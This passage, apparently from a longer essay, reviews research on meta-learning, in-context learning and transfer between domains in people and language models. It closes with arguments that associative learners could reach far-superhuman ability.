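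Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, built a recurrent network that learned this way. Part of a recurrent network's activity at each step feeds back into it at the next, which gives it a short-term memory. At every step, the network received an image of a simulated screen, its own last action and the reward that followed. It had to turn its gaze towards one of two pictures, and new pictures replaced them every six trials. During training, an ordinary error-driven rule adjusted the weights when a reward came or an expected one did not.

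The researchers then froze the weights, and the network still learned each new pair of pictures after a single trial, like Harlow's monkeys. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier version of the experiment, in which the test pictures came from a set of 1,000 that the network had never encountered, so it could not have memorised the answers in training. In the 2018 experiment, however, only 14 of 50 networks with the same design reached the highest level of performance.

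A network with frozen weights can still learn because its activity keeps changing. The weights determine what the network stores in that activity and how it uses it. Once training has set them well, the network can store "the picture of the dog paid off" as a pattern of activity, without forming a new connection. The fast loop can then learn at a very different speed from the slow one. In another task, Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for the weights, but the frozen network adjusted its choices as if its learning rate were orders of magnitude higher. It also learned faster when the chances of reward were changing quickly and slower when they were steady, as people do.

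The researchers think the brain works similarly. They propose that dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, until activity there becomes a learning system of its own. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a later experiment that fits this theory. In a task where the better choice kept switching, improvement from one session to the next depended on changes in the connections of one part of the prefrontal cortex, while learning within a session depended on activity in the same part.

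### Predicting a coin

A simple case shows why adjusting weights to reduce errors produces a second learner. Suppose a network has to predict coin tosses, and every training sequence comes from a new coin. Each coin has its own probability of landing heads, p, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The network never receives p. It predicts each toss from the earlier ones in the sequence, and the training program adjusts its weights to reduce the error.

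What should it predict after three heads in a row? A coin produces three heads with probability p³, and the average of p³ over all the coins is 1/4. It produces four heads with probability p⁴, which averages 1/5. Out of every 20 training sequences, then, about 5 begin with three heads, and 4 of those 5 continue with a fourth. The training error is lowest when the prediction matches this frequency, so the network comes to give heads a probability of 4/5. After h heads in n tosses, the best prediction is

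(h + 1)/(n + 2)

With no tosses this gives 1/2, and after one head it gives 2/3. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a small network with 20 memory units on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses each. When they mapped its memory states, they found nearly the same pattern as in a table that counts heads and tails, although nobody had programmed the network to count.

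The formula is an example of Bayesian inference, which starts with a set of hypotheses, each with a probability, and shifts probability towards those that predicted the data best. Here each possible value of p is a hypothesis. Coins that favour heads are more likely to produce three heads, so seeing three heads makes such coins more probable. The network reaches the same answer without using hypotheses about the coin, because the training sequences already contain the right proportions.

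This works for much more than coins. Suppose that each training sequence comes from a task drawn at random from some collection. Ortega and colleagues show that the lowest possible average error belongs to the predictor

P(next | data) = Σ P(task | data) × P(next | task, data)

Here Σ means adding up over all the tasks. Each task contributes the prediction that would be right if it were the true task, weighted by how probable the task is given the data so far. A large enough, perfectly trained network would therefore behave like a Bayesian learner whose starting beliefs match the mix of tasks in its training.

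Real networks can come close to ideal prediction. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) trained networks on sequences in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones, according to a rule that changes from sequence to sequence. The largest networks matched the best possible predictor, which is known for these sequences. Networks also learned from the output of randomly generated computer programs, as a step towards an ideal predictor for every pattern a computer can produce. Larger networks did better, and large transformers could apply some of what they had learned to other tasks. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), networks learned to adapt quickly when the source of a sequence changed abruptly and without warning.

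### In-context learning

Language models get this kind of practice from the vast number of ordinary documents they train on. A report may define an abbreviation on its first page and use it on the next fifty. If the abbreviation occurs nowhere else, the model's weights can't already hold its meaning, so the model can predict the later pages well only by picking up the meaning from the first page. After training, when a user supplies three addresses in an unusual format, the model can put a fourth into the same format.

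Researchers call this in-context learning. The model adapts to new information in its input while its weights stay fixed. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) explains it as Bayesian prediction carried out by the network's activity, as in the coin predictor. The explanation is idealised, since nobody can list the "tasks" in the text of the internet, and no real model has the lowest possible error. But it shows why training that rewards only good predictions can produce a system that learns from three examples.

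Models can now learn a lot in context. GPT-6 Astra, for example, worked out the rules and goals of the ARC-AGI-3 games while playing, with no further training. It scored much lower when it could carry forward only its notes and not its hidden reasoning. A fast learner evidently needs a good record of what has happened as well as a good way to learn from it.

It also starts from the assumptions that its training gave it. Suppose the coin predictor is given a trick coin with either two heads or two tails. Anybody who knew about the trick would be certain of every toss after the first, but after one head, the network gives the next head a probability of only 2/3. Showing it earlier tosses from other trick coins doesn't help, because it treats everything in its input as tosses of a single coin. If it sees a head from one trick coin, a tail from another, and then a head from the new coin, the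 probability it gives another head falls to 3/5. Only further training, on sequences from trick coins, could correct this.

A language model has a big advantage here because a user can describe the trick in the prompt. Its training text discusses two-headed coins, so it can work out what follows from the description. Its training also covered a much wider range of tasks, which makes this kind of failure rarer but doesn't rule it out. Lake and Baroni's network showed the same weakness when a new word required more repetitions than any instruction in its training.

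### Learning that lasts

What a model learns in context normally disappears when the text ends, partly because of how meta-learning works. In the coin experiment, the training program resets the network's memory before each new sequence so that the network treats each coin as new. In a deployed language model, the slow loop has stopped and only the fast loop is running, so the model also starts each conversation with nothing from the previous one, unless software has saved notes and adds them to the input.

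Animals can get better at learning in general without forgetting the particular things they have learned. Harlow doubted that his monkeys would remember much about individual pairs of objects once they had learned how to learn, but later studies proved him wrong. In one, four monkeys learned 72 pairs thoroughly and still chose correctly about 90% of the time when tested 30 to 210 days later.

Continual learning is the ability to keep acquiring lasting knowledge without losing old knowledge. Saved notes provide some of this ability, but Astra's lower score with notes alone suggests how much they can leave out. Further training can store new knowledge in the weights, at the risk of catastrophic forgetting. Behrouz and colleagues try to let some of what the fast loop learns pass into the slow one, using periods of "sleep" and layers that change at different speeds.

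Another approach is to let a network change its own connections while it works. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Modifying Networks* (2022) describes such a network, which solved a simplified version of Harlow's task, completing five trials in about 35 steps. Its connections ended up different each time but worked equally well. This shows that the fast loop doesn't have to depend on activity alone. The result doesn't solve continual learning, because the network only had to remember one pair of options for a few trials.

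### A learning rule that a machine discovered

In all these experiments, people designed the rule that adjusts the weights. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar et al., 2025), a machine found that rule too. Reinforcement learning means learning from rewards by trial and error, and people developed its earlier rules, such as temporal-difference learning, over decades of research.

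The Google DeepMind researchers trained many game-playing programs at once in different environments. A second network took in each program's predictions, actions and rewards, and produced targets for the program to move towards. The slow loop adjusted this second network to increase the reward the programs earned, so it was searching for a better way to learn rather than a better way to play any one game. Some of the predictions had no preassigned meaning, so the system could learn what was worth predicting.

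The resulting rule beat all the existing ones on a standard set of Atari games. It also beat several leading human-designed methods on difficult tests that were not used to discover it. The second result is more important, because a rule that worked only on Atari might just have exploited features of those games. People still chose the environments, defined the rewards and designed the second network. But the experiment removes one possible objection to the associative view, that an error-driven learner always needs a person to supply its method of learning.

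It is also consistent with much of the associative account. The machine discovered how to choose the targets, but each program still learned by reducing the gap between its outputs and those targets.

### Is the fast learner still associative?

In the simplest cases, it is. The coin predictor's formula can be rewritten as a rule for changing the prediction after each toss:

new prediction = old prediction + (outcome − old prediction)/(n + 3)

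The outcome is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and n is the number of tosses before this one. The update has the same form as Rescorla and Wagner's rule for a single cue, because each change is proportional to the error. The learning rate starts at 1/3 and falls to 1/4, 1/5 and so on. Over three heads in a row, the prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.67, 0.75 and then 0.8. The slow loop has produced an error-driven learner with a learning rate that suits the coins.

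Even "win-stay, lose-shift" can work like this. Suppose an animal begins by expecting a reward of 0.5 from each object and has a learning rate of 1 for objects and 0 for positions. If the first object it chooses gives a reward, that object's value rises to 1 and the animal chooses it again. If not, the value drops to 0 and the animal switches to the other object. On this reading, which is close to Medin's, the monkeys learned which cues to attend to and how much to trust a single result.

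Other fast learners do things that strengthening rewarded actions cannot explain. In one of the 2016 experiments, Wang and colleagues gave a network five turns with eleven levers. One of the first ten levers gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1, and the good lever changed from game to game. The eleventh never gave more than 1, but the exact amount identified the good lever. A reward of 0.2, for instance, meant lever 2. The trained network pulled the eleventh lever first and then the good one four times, for an average total of 20.55. Trying the first ten levers one by one until it found the good one would have averaged 11. The network gave up immediate reward for information, then used that information to choose a lever that had not yet rewarded it in that game.

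A task with two steps provides another example. The player presses one of two buttons. Each usually leads to its own room, but one time in five it leads to the other button's room, and one room is more rewarding than the other. Suppose the player presses left, ends up in the right button's room, and gets a reward there. A learner that just strengthens rewarded actions would press left again. A learner that knows the layout would press right, because that is the more reliable way to get back to that room. Rats and people typically choose as the second learner does, and so did the network, although the rule that trained its weights just strengthens rewarded actions. A more detailed analysis of the choices in the 2018 paper makes the most obvious simpler explanation unlikely, though there could be others.

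In a passage that Rothschild quotes, Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted learning by adjusting parameters to fit statistics with learning by framing hypotheses and testing them against evidence. Meta-learning suggests that the first can produce something very like the second. The coin predictor behaves as if it were weighing hypotheses about the coin, though nobody gave it any hypotheses and its training consisted only of small corrections to its weights. This supports the claim about learning, because it suggests that a basic associative process can produce faster and more flexible ones.

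The evidence supports the claim about amount less clearly. Harlow's monkeys became far better learners by solving more problems, as Thorndike would have hoped. But monkeys that had 2,000 trials on only six pairs of objects were later no better at learning new pairs than monkeys without this practice. In another study, monkeys that practised only on new pairs did better afterwards than monkeys that practised mostly on repeated ones. More association produces a better learner only if the experience is varied enough that the way to succeed is to learn rather than memorise.

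### Beyond the training tasks

A learned way of learning can be worse than a general-purpose one when the world changes. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on pairs of levers whose chances of giving a reward always added up to 1, so getting no reward from one lever was evidence that the other was better. These networks did very well on new pairs like these. On pairs whose chances were unrelated, they did worse than networks trained on unrelated levers, because they still treated results from one lever as evidence about the other.

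Smaller changes did little harm. Networks trained on levers that gave a reward 25% and 75% of the time did well on the harder choice between 40% and 60%, about as well as networks trained on that choice. But training on the harder choice prepared networks poorly for easier ones, perhaps because the levers differed so little that the networks had trouble learning from them.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how badly an imperfectly trained predictor can do on a rare task. Let w be the task's share of the training mix, and let η be the amount, in bits, by which the network's average training loss exceeds the lowest possible. The total of the network's squared errors on that task, however long the sequence, is at most about

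1.1 × [log₂(1/w) + η/w]

The first term is roughly the price of working out which task this is, and even a perfect predictor has to pay something like it. The second comes from imperfect training. If η is only 0.01, they compare as follows:

| Task's share of training | Cost of identifying the task | Possible cost of imperfect training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
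| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | 10,000 |

The second error term grows so fast because training barely penalises mistakes in rare situations. A network can make terrible predictions on a one-in-a-million task and still have a low average error. Averaged over all tasks, weighted by how often they appear in training, the extra error is only about η. Li and Teng suggest that this helps to explain why language models can score well on benchmarks and still fail badly in unusual situations.

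These are worst cases. To prove that the second term can't be made much smaller, Li and Teng constructed a predictor that guesses blindly after a rare opening. A real network may do much better on a rare task if the task resembles common ones. Developers can also add examples of rare tasks that matter, which raises w and lowers the possible error, but they have to know which tasks those are. The formula gives no guarantee for a task that is neither in the training mix nor a blend of tasks that are.

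## Does learning in one domain carry over to another?

Transfer is the effect of learning one thing on performance at another, and it largely determines how well a learner handles tasks outside its training. If learning mathematics also made a machine better at law and medicine, each domain it mastered would make the others easier. Without any transfer, the machine would need enough experience in every separate domain to become superintelligent, and it would do badly wherever experience was scarce.

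In *Cognitive training*, Gobet and Sala call transfer "near" when the two domains are closely related, as when studying algebra helps with geometry, and "far" when they are only loosely related, as when studying algebra helps with Chinese. Only a minority of cases are hard to classify.

### Identical elements

Around 1900, educators commonly defended teaching Latin and mathematics because they thought these subjects strengthened general powers, such as attention and judgement, that pupils could then use on anything. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested this idea with pairs of tasks so similar that improvement in one should have carried over easily to the other.

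In one experiment, six people practised estimating the areas of paper rectangles and checked the real area after each guess. All of them improved. Before and after this practice, they also estimated the areas of triangles, circles and irregular shapes of similar sizes, without checking the answers. Three people's errors on these shapes fell by 17% to 30%, and two people did worse. The sixth person's errors fell by 81%. This person had noticed that they tended to guess too low, and could correct for it whatever the shape.

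Other people practised marking certain kinds of words on a page. One of them, W., spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs, and became 30% faster and made half as many errors. But W.'s time for marking other parts of speech fell only from 42 minutes 36 seconds to 40 minutes 55 seconds, and the errors rose from 15 to 50. Even the small gain in speed may not have come from the verb practice, since eight people who took three similar tests twice, with no training in between, became 5% to 14% faster.

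Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task improves performance on another only where the two have identical elements. Learning to add helps with multiplication, for example, because multiplying large numbers involves adding. We would expect this if learning consists of forming links between particular situations and particular responses, because a link helps with a new task only if that task uses it.

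Thorndike and Woodworth admitted that their experiments were rough, with few people and pages of unequal difficulty. Another weakness is that almost anything can count as an element in the theory. Thorndike included general principles and ideas about method, such as the habit of correcting for low guesses. This makes the theory more plausible, since some elements, such as being able to read, are useful nearly everywhere. But if psychologists can identify the shared element only after seeing the transfer, the theory can explain any result and predicts very little.

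### Chess, music and memory training

More recently, psychologists have tried to produce far transfer by teaching children chess or music, or by having people practise tasks that strain working memory, in the hope of improving reasoning or school results. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, with data from 21,968 participants in all.

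They measured how much more the trained group improved than the control group, in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. On an IQ test, one standard deviation is 15 points. An active control group does another mentally demanding activity, so its members also expect to benefit, and comparing the trained group with them removes placebo effects. The figures in the last column of the table are also corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor studies that found an effect.

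| Training and outcome | All studies | Active controls only | Also corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, far transfer in children | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Music, far transfer in children | 0.19 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Working memory, far transfer in children | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Working memory, far transfer in adults | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| All programmes, far transfer | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
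| Working memory, near transfer to other memory tasks | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

(The rows for children exclude those with learning disabilities. "All programmes" includes video games and games that combine mental and physical exercise.) Even the uncorrected average for far transfer, 0.12, would equal less than 2 IQ points, and most of it disappears when the control group is active. Near transfer also shrinks but doesn't disappear. Sala and Gobet's *Working memory training in typically developing children*, a separate analysis of 41 studies, found that near transfer was proportional to the similarity between the trained task and the test, as Thorndike would have expected.

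The evidence is thinner for chess, where only three studies had an active control group. When there was no clear evidence of an effect, Sala and colleagues generally chose the corrected estimate closest to zero. This favours their conclusion, but the average was only 0.04 even before correction. The result for music is disputed. *Near and far transfer*, which reanalyses a later study by Sala and Gobet, finds that music training does have a significant effect. It objects that the study left out near-transfer results for the music groups but not for the active control groups.

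Some researchers reply that an average of zero could hide benefits for some people. Gobet and Sala answer that if the average is zero and some people gain, others must lose, and there is no reason chess or memory exercises should damage anyone's mind. This argument is good against large hidden benefits but weak against small ones. If one person in ten gained 0.2 standard deviations and everyone else stayed the same, the average gain would be 0.02, which these studies couldn't distinguish from zero.

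### How people can be general learners anyway

People may be able to learn such a wide range of things, even if little carries over between them, because they use the same general ability to learn each one. A child can learn to swim, speak French and do long division even if none of these helps with the others. Sala and colleagues argue that people who excel in several fields learn everything faster, so someone who is good at both chess and physics need not have become good at physics through chess.

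Most far transfer may also happen before people take part in an experiment. Reading, counting and following an explanation help with almost every later subject, but volunteers in training studies usually have these skills already. A few weeks of memory exercises can add little to these skills. Years of schooling do appear to raise general ability, though only modestly.

Most of these experiments also measured how well people did on a new task, not how quickly they learned it. Thorndike and Woodworth recognised this gap in their own work. Practice at one thing might leave a person no better at another at first, but able to improve at it faster. Harlow's monkeys did become faster learners, but their new problems were very similar to the old ones, so the result is evidence only for near transfer.

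An association learner could therefore be general in the way a person is, by applying one good learning process to plenty of experience in each domain. Far transfer would then matter less where experience is easy to get, but it would still matter in domains where nobody has experience yet, such as an unexplored branch of science.

### Training a language model in one domain

Researchers can run a cleaner experiment on a language model than on a person, because they can control exactly what it practises. Many have trained a model on one kind of problem and tested it on others. The training is usually reinforcement learning, with a program that rewards correct answers.

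Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 14 billion weights, and gave it further training only on mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning. They trained another to imitate correct solutions that a larger model had written. These are the scores, in per cent:

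| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Conversational questions | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics, science and planning. But the one that imitated solutions became worse at programming and following instructions, while the one that learned by trial and error improved on every test in the table. Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning had mainly made the model more likely to use words such as "but" and "so", which connect steps in an argument. Imitation had made it more likely to use many other words that had little to do with the task. Words like "but" and "so" are useful in almost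 any kind of reasoning, so they are good candidates for Thorndike's identical elements.

Other results are less encouraging. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly available models with earlier versions that had not yet had reinforcement learning. On average, the training raised accuracy by 2.87 percentage points in the domains it covered and lowered it by 3.19 points elsewhere. One model gained 30 points in programming, the domain it was trained on, and lost 23 in others. The models had been trained in different ways, so the researchers also trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on programming and one on subjects such as law and medicine. Training on mathematics helped with programming and vice versa, but neither helped with subjects such as law and medicine. Training on those subjects helped somewhat with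 both mathematics and programming.

The two studies' results probably differ largely because their models had been trained differently beforehand. Hu and colleagues deliberately chose models that could already follow instructions and answer questions properly, whereas Qwen3-14B-Base had mainly learned to predict text. Any practice at working through problems might therefore have improved its scores in every domain. Its planning score rose from 10.7% to 65.4% after training on mathematics problems, probably because it learned to use what it already knew, since those problems are unlikely to have taught it about planning.

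Several other experiments support the same conclusion. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a small model that practised games did poorly at them, but its algebra results improved by 21.8%. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that training in other domains improves results a lot in mathematics, programming and science, but only a little in logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables. Its explanation is that the model learned a great deal about the first group in its original training, and any reinforcement learning can bring this knowledge out.

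Experiments in 2026 found a similar pattern. According to *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model's mathematics improved with practice in any of four domains, but its logic and puzzle-solving improved mainly with practice at logic and puzzles. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates the minimum performance guaranteed in one domain for a model trained in another. For nine of the twelve pairs of domains, this minimum was higher than the original model's performance. The most isolated domain was writing database queries, which have a strict syntax of their own.

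Practice in one domain can also help with a second and harm a third. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), practice at mathematics raised a model's average score on puzzles from 9.07% to as much as 24.08%, but made its programming worse. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares training on problems with checkable answers with training on open-ended conversation, where a second model judges the replies. Conversation training also greatly improved reasoning and programming. Training on checkable problems improved reasoning but improved conversation far less than conversation training did.

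The clearest recent case of transfer is in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), where a model learned to predict how a computer would respond to typed commands. Its score on this task rose from 32.8 to 47.0. It also became better at predicting what would happen in software projects (52.0 to 63.5), web searches (20.2 to 32.0) and calls to outside tools (53.5 to 58.5), without any practice on them. *Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes this transfer to general knowledge of how environments respond to actions and how errors spread. But the gains appeared within the first 10 steps of training, which is very fast for learning something new, so here too the model may have been drawing on what it already knew.

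These experiments show that a machine with broad knowledge can get better at using much of it by practising in one domain. The gains are much larger than any that children have made from learning chess or music, but they don't show that machines are better at far transfer, because the original training had already covered nearly every domain in the tests, and mathematics and programming are fairly similar.

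### A general factor in AI test scores

If abilities carry over freely, a model that is good at one thing should be good at others. Language models show this pattern, as people do. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and a single general factor accounted for much of the variation. Ryan Burnell and colleagues had earlier needed three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, to describe the performance of 29 models on 27 tasks.

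A general factor could arise without any transfer, because developers train their models on much the same material. When a company trains a larger model on more text, the added text includes more law and more chemistry. Scores in both subjects go up, even if nothing the model learned about law helped it with chemistry. Suppose the training budget accounts for 80% of the variation between models on every test, and the rest is unrelated from test to test. Any two tests will then have a correlation of 0.8. This resembles Thomson's explanation of human test scores, in which a general factor appears although no general power exists.

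Experiments that train a model in a single domain can separate these explanations, which comparing finished models can't do because their training differs in many ways at once. The experiments suggest that both explanations are partly right. Training in one domain does improve performance in some others, but too unevenly to explain why nearly all scores rise together.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence

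Scores have another limitation, which François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, pointed out in 2019. A developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough practice or enough built-in knowledge, so skill alone reveals little about intelligence. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. His full formula is complicated, but for a system that reaches a given level of skill at a task, the core of it is

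generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from what the system has practised. Priors are what the system knew about the task at the start, and experience is what it has learned from since. If two people with the same background reach the same standard at a new game, one after 50 rounds and the other after 500, the first is more intelligent by this measure. A chess program that reached the same standard after millions of games would score very low.

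Chollet designed the original ARC puzzles to require little prior knowledge or experience. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the player must apply the rule to a new grid. The rules involve only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games and compares the number of actions the player uses with the number people need. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9%, achieved with software that preserved its reasoning, therefore reflects efficiency as well as skill.

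How intelligent this makes Astra depends on what counts as experience. Within each game, it learned from fewer actions than most people need. If its original training also counts, it had vastly more experience than any person, and its efficiency looks much worse. But people also come to the games with years of handling objects and whatever evolution has given them, and nobody knows how to express this in the same units as a model's training. We can use Chollet's measure to explain why a high score may not mean high intelligence, but we can't yet use it to rank people and machines on one scale.

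### Sutton's and Sutskever's doubts

In late 2025 two prominent researchers said that today's methods generalise badly. Sutton said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September that gradient descent makes a network solve the problems it trains on, but nothing in it makes the solution work well on new ones. He thought that networks that do generalise well do so because researchers have adjusted them until they do. In November Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who becomes superb at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice, but will probably do less well later in life than a student who became nearly as good after 100 hours.

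The results from 2026 count against the strong version of Sutton's claim. The model in *Qwen-AgentWorld* got better at predicting web searches by practising typed commands, though nobody designed it to do so. Sutton's point about researchers is harder to dismiss. Huan and colleagues trained both copies of their model on the same mathematics problems, and whether the benefits carried over to other domains depended on the training method people chose. An algorithm that generalised well by itself would not be so sensitive to that choice.

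Sutskever's comparison still fits training, but it now fits learning within a single task less well. Leading models at first failed almost completely at ARC-AGI-3, as his comparison would suggest, but Astra then learned most of the games more efficiently than a typical person. In training, the improvements in logic and puzzles that required practice in those domains are what one would expect of the student with 10,000 hours. A machine can therefore learn a new task quickly and still need a great deal of experience to develop that ability.

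### Strange intelligence

If learning spreads unevenly, ability should be uneven too. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that AI systems will combine superhuman performance at some tasks with failures that few people would make. For example, some image-recognition programs identify most pictures correctly but can mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Similarly, the model that imitated mathematics solutions quadrupled its score in competition mathematics while its ability to follow instructions collapsed, which doesn't happen to people who study mathematics.

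Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. The number of possible goals and environments is huge, and there is no correct way to weight them. A machine might rank above people under one reasonable weighting and below them under another. They conclude that a single scale of intelligence is arbitrary, and they doubt that general intelligence is one real thing. They also warn against judging an AI system by one kind of test. People who do well on IQ tests tend to have other abilities as well, but a machine with the same score may not. One absurd mistake doesn't show that a machine is unintelligent either, any more than optical illusions show that people are.

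This is a convincing case against summing up an AI system in one number. The general factor in test scores weakens that case only a little, because benchmarks cover a small and familiar part of what a machine might have to do, and a high average can hide a serious weakness.

This argument is less convincing as a case against superintelligence. How tasks are weighted matters only when each side is better at some of them. A machine that did better than people at every task would come out ahead under any weighting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this is unlikely, because people will probably keep some advantages as long as their minds are built differently from machines. But a difference in design guarantees only a different pattern of strengths. An adult and a five-year-old also have different patterns of strengths, and the adult can still be better at nearly everything.

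## Why might the associative view make far-superhuman ability more likely?

If people are intelligent because they form associations well, a machine that forms them much better should be much more intelligent. In steps, the argument is:

1. Human ability comes from a general association learner.
2. Such a learner becomes more capable as it gains connections, experience and speed.
3. Machines can have far more of all three than people.
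4. Therefore machines can far exceed human ability.

Thorndike believed something close to the first two premises long before anyone could build such a machine. The argument doesn't need the premise about humans. If machines become more capable as they gain connections, experience and speed, they can overtake people regardless of how people think. The premise about humans mainly gives us reason to expect that a machine won't lack anything essential if it learns only by association. It mattered more when machines were far behind people at nearly everything.

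### The brain as a general learner

Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) defends the premise about humans in detail. Cannell opposes the theory that the mind is a collection of specialised programs, each evolved for a task such as recognising faces or choosing a mate. In his view, a baby's brain starts with a way of learning, a reward system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and learns nearly everything else.

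His best evidence is an experiment, published in 2000, in which researchers redirected the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That area developed the edge detectors typical of visual areas, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as normal ferrets. Similarly, some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, which they process largely in brain regions that other people use for sight.

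A reader objected that the same brain regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and that damage to one region can cause a very specific disability, such as an inability to recognise faces. Cannell had a good answer about damage. The brain has to store even a learned skill somewhere, so damage there would destroy it just as it would destroy an inborn one. The reader also pointed out that neural networks needed vastly more examples than people do, which suggests that people start with stronger expectations about the world. This objection is harder to answer. Language models can now learn from a few examples in their input, but only after enormous training has given them expectations of their own.

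The ferret experiment shows that one sensory area can learn to do another's job, but it is weaker evidence that reasoning and planning come from the same process. Cannell's theory also includes a control system that passes information between brain regions, much as a computer's processor runs a program. His theory therefore supports the view that the brain learns by association, but not that thinking is only association.

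Scott Alexander reached a similar view in a 2016 Slate Star Codex blog post that he labelled uninformed speculation. Neural networks had recently begun to match people at recognising speech and faces. From what he called the engineer's perspective, recognition is one tool among many, and a general intelligence would still need parts that nobody had invented. From the biologist's perspective, the whole brain uses similar cells to do similar things. The frontal lobe, which people use for planning, probably evolved from areas that fish used for perception. If so, researchers who can build something like the brain's sensory areas may be close to building the rest.

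Alexander also noticed that perception and judgement go wrong in similar ways. For example, a grey shape looks white against a dark background, and a mediocre option looks good next to worse ones. Developments since 2016 support the biologist's perspective, because networks trained by the same basic method now write, plan and prove theorems. But the engineers were also partly right, as these networks rely on designed parts such as attention.

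Alexander was mostly interested in what machines might want, but one of his readers extended the discussion to superintelligence. The reader suggested that a network as intelligent as a person would presumably get smarter on a larger computer with more nodes. But a larger computer by itself only lets a trained network run faster or in more copies. To make the network bigger, someone would have to add nodes and train them, then test whether it had become smarter.

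Cannell was more confident. He endorsed the economist Robin Hanson's prediction that the abilities of superintelligences will come "mainly from vast mental content and computational resources", with improvements in their basic design mattering much less. This applies the claim about amount to machines. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a related claim about today's systems in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He thinks the many methods in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

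### Expertise and feedback

Research on human experts suggests which specific abilities a machine could improve on. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes expertise as combining pattern recognition with simulation of what might happen.

One of Sotala's examples, from the psychologist Gary Klein, is a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was much hotter and quieter than it should have been. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out before the floor collapsed. The fire was in a basement he didn't know about. The lieutenant at first attributed his decision to extrasensory perception, but Sotala attributes it to an automatic comparison with fires the lieutenant remembered. An association learner could do this, since it only has to notice that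 its predictions are failing.

When people lack relevant experience, they rely on mental simulation. A firefighter who has to lift somebody out of an awkward spot may imagine attaching the harness in different places and work out which would cause an injury. This requires a model of how bodies and ropes behave, which the firefighter has built from experience but which is more than a set of associations. Sotala concludes that machines could be substantially better than people at both recognition and simulation, even though some things are hard for any mind to predict.

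But experience does not always produce expertise. In 1992, the psychologist James Shanteau compared professions and found that weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers perform badly. A forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and soon finds out whether it was right, whereas a parole officer gets much less useful feedback. Ability therefore grows with experience only if the learner can find out when it is wrong, so a machine with a thousand careers' worth of experience as a parole officer might still be bad at the job.

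### The advantages of digital minds

The premise that machines can have far more connections, experience and speed is the easiest to defend. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital minds have over biological ones, all of which grow as computers improve. Some directly expand association learning, but others help any kind of mind.

| Advantage | What it allows | Does it enlarge association learning? |
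|---|---|---|
| Faster input and output | Reading several books in seconds | Yes, by adding experience |
| Faster internal processing | Thinking more quickly, or about more things at once | Partly, since it speeds up learning and reasoning alike |
| Larger memory | Memorising large parts of the internet and keeping more in mind | Yes, by storing more links |
| Freedom from any one body | Moving to a better computer | Not by itself |
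| Perfect copying | Duplicating a mind with everything it has learned | Not within one mind, though each copy starts with all the links |
| Sharing of experience | Learning directly from what other copies have done | Yes, by pooling the experience of many learners |

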